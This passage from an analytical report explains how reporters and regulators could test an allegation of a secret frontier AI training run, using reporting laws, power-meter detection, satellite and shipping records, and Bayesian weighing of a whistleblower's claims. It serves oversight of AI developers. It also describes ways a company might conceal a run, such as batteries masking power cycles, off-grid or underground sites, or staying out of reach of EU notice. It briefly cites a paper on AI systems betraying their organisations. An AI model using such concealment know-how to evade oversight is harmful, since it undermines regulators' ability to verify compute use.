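California's energy regulator will soon receive much better electricity figures. AB 1577 was one of seven data center bills that the governor signed on 21 September 2026, as reported in CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026) applies to data centers with an electrical capacity of at least 10 MW. Their operators must report at least once a year, with figures for each month, including:

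- the highest load and total energy consumption
- the installed capacity of the computing equipment and the PUE
- electricity generated on site and the fuel used to produce it

An operator could not avoid these reports by taking its site off the grid. If the site did little besides a 100-day training run, the monthly figures might show roughly when the run began and ended. But the public will see only anonymised totals, and the law sets no date for the first reports. The operator reports for the whole building, whoever rents the equipment, so a developer such as Anthropic might never appear by name. The EU's energy reports, described earlier, are also confidential for individual sites and contain only annual figures.

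Courts, congressional committees and some agencies can also compel companies to produce records, usually as part of a lawsuit or investigation.

### What regulators receive without asking

Some laws require developers to notify a regulator about large models. They differ in whether the duty begins with training, internal use or public release.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws in force that can require notice during training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP. The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission asked companies to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. A 100-day run of 5e26 FLOP would pass the threshold on its second day, so the Commission should know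 about it by day 16.

However, the Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market. It largely exempts research and development before that point, and it might never cover a model that a company used only internally. An American company could therefore argue that it had no duty to report a training run if it did not plan to offer the resulting model in Europe.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, and officials may not reveal confidential information from a notification. If the Commission refused to comment on an alleged run, outsiders could infer almost nothing from the refusal.

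California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by training in stages. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Every three months, or on another schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

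SB 53 does not require developers to report the start of a training run. A developer could finish the 5e26 FLOP run without telling the state, and the first official record might be a summary written after employees had begun using the model. That summary would not have to include the dates of the training or the amount of computing used. The law also exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

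As amended in 2026, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. An ordinary training run is not an incident under either law.

The US federal government came close to requiring reports on training itself. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report plans to train models with more than 1e26 FLOP. They also had to report the location and size of any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 1e20 operations a second, which is about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision. The 5e26 FLOP run would have exceeded both limits. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on activities planned for the next six months, so officials would normally have heard about a run before it began.

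President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. Congress does not seem to have passed a replacement. A separate January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, but it also appears never to have taken effect.

| Rule | Threshold | When a 100-day run of 5e26 FLOP crosses it | What creates the duty | Status in November 2026 |
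|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 FLOP | Day 2 | Training, if the model is covered by EU law | In force |
| California SB 53 | 1e26 FLOP | Day 20 | Internal use and release | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 1e26 FLOP | Day 20 | Much as in California | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| US order of 2023 | 1e26 FLOP | Reportable when planned | Plans to train; owning a large cluster | Revoked |

An official who has received a notification may still not know whether it describes the run the employee means. The employee could help by giving regulators the model's internal name and the date training began. If the company had a duty to report that run and no notification matched, the regulator would have a specific omission to investigate.

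### Foreign governments

No treaty forbids a government from photographing another country from space, and the United Nations principles on remote sensing, adopted in 1986, do not require the other country's consent. A government can use its own satellites, which may be better than commercial ones, or buy commercial images.

A government has the most legal power over companies that operate or sell in its territory, so the EU's notification rule can apply to an American developer. Governments on the supply route can also see records that American reporters cannot. Taiwan's customs service, for instance, receives declarations for servers exported from Taiwan, including by air.

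Foreigners may request records under the federal Freedom of Information Act, but American intelligence agencies may not release records to foreign governments under it. Recruiting an employee to hand over documents would be a serious crime, since the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 provides for up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Governments sometimes take that risk, as the Soviet Union did with British documents about the uranium bomb, so they may know of a run that nobody could lawfully have told them about.

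### Access to each kind of evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | Who can lawfully get it | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Satellite companies; the EU for Sentinel-2 | Anyone, subject to the seller's terms | Hours to days |
| Aerial and drone images | Whoever makes the flight | Anyone who follows aviation, state and trade-secret law | Same day |
| Permits, deeds and officials' emails | State and local governments | Anyone, or only state citizens in some places; exemptions apply | Immediate if online, otherwise weeks to months |
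| Turbine emissions | Air regulators | Anyone | Weeks to months |
| Detailed power readings | Utility, grid operator and data center | The holders; rarely anyone else | Seconds to days |
| Energy reports for each site | California's energy regulator; EU authorities | Regulators; the public sees only totals | Up to a year or more |
| Ship manifests | US Customs | Anyone, unless the importer has asked for confidentiality | Days |
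| Air cargo records | Carriers and customs services | Governments and the companies involved | Days, but not public |
| Cloud contracts | Developer and provider | Investors and the public, if filed, often with redactions | Four business days to several months |
| Company accounts | The company | Anyone if it is listed; otherwise its investors and lenders | Up to 45 days after most quarters |
| Cloud usage records | Provider and developer | The holders, or others with their consent | Immediate |
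| Notice of a large model under EU law | European Commission | Commission officials | Two weeks after the threshold |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | State officials | About three months |
| Internal logs of a run | Developer | Officials and lawyers, through a protected disclosure; reporters, if someone leaks them | Unpredictable |

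## One allegation worked through

The company, campus and findings in this example are invented. A developer has a well-known 300 MW campus with three identical buildings, which it says it uses for research and serving customers. In August, an employee tells a reporter that the company has been using all of Building 3 since June to train an undisclosed model.

Each building can draw 100 MW, which leaves about 71 MW for IT equipment at a PUE of 1.4. Filled with GB200s, Building 3 would have the computing capacity of about 86,000 H100s. That is just enough for the 100-day run of 5e26 FLOP, so the allegation is physically possible.

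### The starting odds

The calculation starts from a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. This is a judgement, since nobody seems to have recorded how often allegations like this turn out to be true, and another person might reasonably start at 5% or 20%. The 10% already takes account of the employee's statement, so later steps do not count it again.

The calculation also depends on what Building 3 would be used for if the employee were wrong. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires American intelligence analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations. The building might be serving customers, or training a model that isn't secret, such as the next version of an announced one. The example assumes that if the allegation is false, there is still a 50% chance that the building is running another large training job. This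 assumption affects the result more than any other.

### Seven kinds of evidence

Each ratio in the table assumes that the investigator already knows the findings in the rows above it.

| Evidence | Invented finding | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Building 3 is finished and its fans are turning | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.05 | Judgement |
| Permits | Generators for about 100 MW | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | Judgement |
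| Chips | Enough GB200s arrived by May | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.15 | Judgement |
| Contracts and accounts | Research spending rose over the summer | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.30 | Judgement |
| Hiring | No unusual advertisements or moves | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Judgement |
| Hourly consumption | High and steady | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.36 | Judgement |
| Fast power meter | A training cycle | 1.07 | 1.66 | 3.57 | Published error rates from a simulation, plus the 50% assumption |

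The central ratios multiply to

$$1.02 \times 1.00 \times 1.06 \times 1.10 \times 0.98 \times 1.20 \times 1.66 \approx 2.3$$

The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2.3 to 9, which is a probability of about 20%.

The meter's ratio may look surprisingly low. The tracker's ratio of 96 in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (96% detected, 1% false alarms) compares a building that has a large training run with one that has none. If there is a probability $q$ that the building would be training something else anyway, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$ give

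$$\text{ratio} = \frac{d}{q\,d + (1-q)\,f}$$

With $q$ at 50%, the ratio is only 1.98, and a perfect meter would raise it only to 2.

The meter also partly repeats the evidence from the hourly readings. Suppose 90% of buildings with a large training job have a steady load, and 60% of other buildings do too. A steady load then raises $q$ from 50% to 60%, which lowers the meter's ratio to 1.66. The two power records have a combined ratio of 1.99, almost the same as the meter's alone. Multiplying their separate ratios, 1.20 for the hourly readings and 1.98 for the meter, would give 2.38 because it counts some of the evidence twice.

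For the low and high columns, $q$ is 90% and 20%. The other rows simply use the least and most favourable values that seem reasonable. The results also depend on the starting probability:

| Starting probability | Low (ratio 1.0) | Central (2.3) | High (7.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 29% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 46% |
| 20% | 20% | 37% | 66% |

Most of the increase comes from the two power records, which a reporter probably could not get. The other five kinds of evidence have a combined ratio of 1.17, which would raise a 10% probability to 11 or 12%. Even at their most favourable, they would raise it to only 15%.

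### The same allegation about an unknown site

The image had almost no effect in that example because nobody doubted that Building 3 existed. Suppose the employee had instead given the address of an unmarked building on an industrial estate. If the allegation is true, a 100 MW data center stands there. If it is false, there might still be a 20% chance of finding an ordinary, unannounced data center there.

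All the percentages in this table are judgements.

| Evidence | Chance if a data center is there | Chance if not | Ratio on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image shows large cooling equipment | 95% | 1% | 4.8 |
| A permit lists rows of generators | 70% | 5% | 3.9 |
| Shipping records show deliveries of AI servers | 30% | 1% | 4.4 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives 82, which would raise a 10% probability to 90%, but the correct probability is about 36%. All three records exist because somebody built a data center at that address, and they are not evidence of anything further. If the investigator were certain that the data center existed, the ratio would be 100% divided by 20%, or 5. The three records together come very close to that limit, and the image alone would have raised the probability to 35%.

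The permit and the shipping records can still help check whether the analyst has mistaken a factory's equipment in the image for a data center's, but they can't show whose model the chips are training.

Published estimates can hide this kind of overlap. Epoch AI bases its timeline of both power and computing capacity at Google's Omaha site on satellite images, regulatory filings and information about which chips were available. Someone who cited the power figure, the chip count and a permit as three separate confirmations would be counting some of the same evidence more than once.

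A simple way to avoid the mistake is to ask how surprising the second finding would be to someone who already knew the first. Someone who knew that a building had 100 MW of cooling equipment would expect a generator permit, but would still be surprised by an internal message about the training run.

### A company that denies any training there

Now suppose the allegation is again about Building 3, and the company replies that it has done no training of any kind there since June. The denial hardly changes the odds that the allegation is true, because a company would probably deny it either way. But it makes the power meter far more useful, because the company can no longer explain a training cycle in its readings as work on an announced model.

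A company that has denied a run also has a reason to disguise it. Against the hardest disguise in the simulation, the day-long test detected 87% of runs with a false-alarm rate of 0.15%, a ratio of 580. That false-alarm rate is based on only three alarms, and the study's 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.44% corresponds to ratios from about 200 to 1,700.

Even the lowest of these would raise a 10% probability to 96%. That is too good to rely on, because a real building may contain regular batch jobs or cycling equipment that the simulation left out. The result depends mainly on how common such cycles are:

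| Innocent buildings with a persistent cycle | Ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15%, as in the simulation | 580 | 98% |
| 1% | 87 | 91% |
| 5% | 17 | 66% |
| 20% | 4.4 | 33% |

Only the first row is based on a published false-alarm rate. The 5% in the third row seems a reasonable guess for a building whose equipment nobody has examined.

If the company had denied only "frontier training", its denial could still have been true, because adjusting existing models in Building 3 can also produce a cycle. A genuine training cycle would show that the broader denial was false, but not that the run was as large as the employee said.

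### Testing the employee's details

Outsiders can also assess the employee as a source. British police grade a source's reliability separately from how the source learned the information, as the College of Policing's *Intelligence report* explains. This employee has never given the reporter information before, so the source grade would be "untested". The information would get an A if the employee had seen the training job on a control screen, and a C if a colleague had described it. It could move from C to B if separate first-hand information confirmed it.

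The confirmation must come from a different original source. An anonymous post describing the same run would not count as confirmation if the employee had written it or its author had heard the story from the employee.

The reporter should write down the details the employee gave before checking any of them, so that the wrong ones count too. The percentages below are again judgements.

| Detail | Chance of being right with inside knowledge of the building | Chance without it | Ratio |
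|---|---|---|---|
| The company refitted Building 3, not 1 or 2, in May | 95% | 33% | 2.9 |
| A new load started on 8 June | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| The name of the cabling contractor | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| An unannounced four-hour outage on 19 July | 70% | 1% | 70 |

If all four details were right and the errors were independent, the combined ratio would be more than 30,000, and the employee would almost certainly have inside knowledge of the building. But an electrician could know all four details without knowing what the chips were computing.

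The effect on the allegation itself is much smaller. Suppose that if the secret run is real, there is a 90% chance that the person alleging it has inside knowledge of the building. If it is not real, the chance might still be 45%, since employees with access can misunderstand a routine job or lie about it. Confirming the inside knowledge then has a likelihood ratio of 2, however many details the reporter checks. In the original example, it would raise the probability of a secret run from 20% to 34%.

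The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller had told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. The court ruled that the police could not search him just because he matched the description. Anyone at the bus stop could see his shirt, so describing it accurately did not show that the caller knew about a hidden gun. The court also noted that the caller had made no predictions, so the police could not test what the caller knew.

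The reporter can ask the employee for predictions. A correct prediction of next Tuesday's maintenance shutdown would be further evidence of inside knowledge, but a prediction about the training job itself would be a better test. For example, the employee might say that the company will enlarge each batch of data on Thursday and that the power cycle will lengthen from two seconds to three. A fast meter could measure that change, and an electrician would be unlikely to know it was planned. A correct prediction would still not show that the run was secret.

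Wrong details should lower confidence. If the utility's records show no outage on 19 July, the ratio for inside knowledge is 30% divided by 99%, or 0.3. If the employee said that Building 3 contained 100,000 H100s, the claim would be physically impossible, because the building can draw only 100 MW and that many H100s would draw about 130 MW, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

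ODNI also tells analysts to consider a source's motives and the possibility of deception. An employee with a grievance could surround one false claim with many true details. The reporter therefore needs evidence about the secrecy itself, such as an instruction to leave the run out of a report to a regulator. An authentic internal log would raise the probability from 34% to 96%, using the earlier likelihood ratio of 50.

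### When missing evidence counts

Failing to find a trace lowers the probability that the run took place only if a real run would probably have left that trace and the investigator would probably have found it. The table lists the chances of finding nothing.

| What the investigator does not find | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment at the unmarked address | 5% | 80% | 0.06 | 0.7% |
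| A training cycle in Building 3, after the denial | 13% | 95% | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| The same, if batteries hide 90% of all cycles | 90% | 99.5% | 0.90 | 9.1% |
| Unusual hiring | 90% | 92% | 0.98 | 9.8% |
| A new building permit at the known campus | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 10% |

The 13% in the second row is the published miss rate for the hardest disguise, and the other figures are judgements. If the employee gave the right address, an ordinary image showing a warehouse there almost refutes the allegation. The lack of a new permit for Building 3 is not evidence either way, because the building was already there.

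Looking for longer does not always help. In the simulation, the day-long test would have missed 25 of the 200 runs with the hardest disguise, however long it continued. Most runs missed on the first day would therefore also be missed on the thirtieth, so a month without an alarm would lower the 1.5% only slightly.

A second detection method helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose satellite images and electricity records each miss 30% of hidden sites. If the misses are independent, only 9% of sites escape both. But a company that puts its servers underground and generates its own power might evade both methods. If both methods always miss the same sites, the figure stays at 30%. Koopmanschap and Barten sensibly rate each method twice, once for a site that nobody is trying to hide and once for one that is actively concealed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*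 gives underwater data centers as an example of sites that would be hard to find.

People responsible for security often give too much weight to finding nothing, even though the most capable spies may never be found. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on employees and AI systems that betray their organisations, warns that organisations underestimate the problem because they treat a lack of evidence as proof that nothing is wrong.

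The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the company has hidden the run well. If finding a trace would make the allegation more likely, failing to find it must make the allegation at least slightly less likely. A sudden gap in a regular record is different, because the gap needs an explanation. If the company had published monthly water figures for Building 3 for years and stopped in June, that could be weak evidence for the allegation.

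### Stating the result

After the physical evidence and the test of the employee's details, the probability for the original example is 34%. The low and high ratios give 18% and 63%. On the probability scales in both the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) and the American standards, 34% is "unlikely" and 63% is "likely".

A probability does not show how good the evidence behind it is. The UK government therefore adds a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence, based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The rating here would have to be low because the source is untested, most of the ratios are guesses, and nobody has tried the meter's detection method on a real site.

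ODNI forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, senior readers' questions showed that the combination confused them. The reporter could write: "It is unlikely, with a probability of about one in three, that the company is secretly training a model in Building 3. We have low confidence in this estimate, because it depends mostly on our own judgements." The American standards also call for a list of findings that would change the assessment. This list would include an authentic log of the run and reliable records showing that Building 3 spent the summer serving customers.
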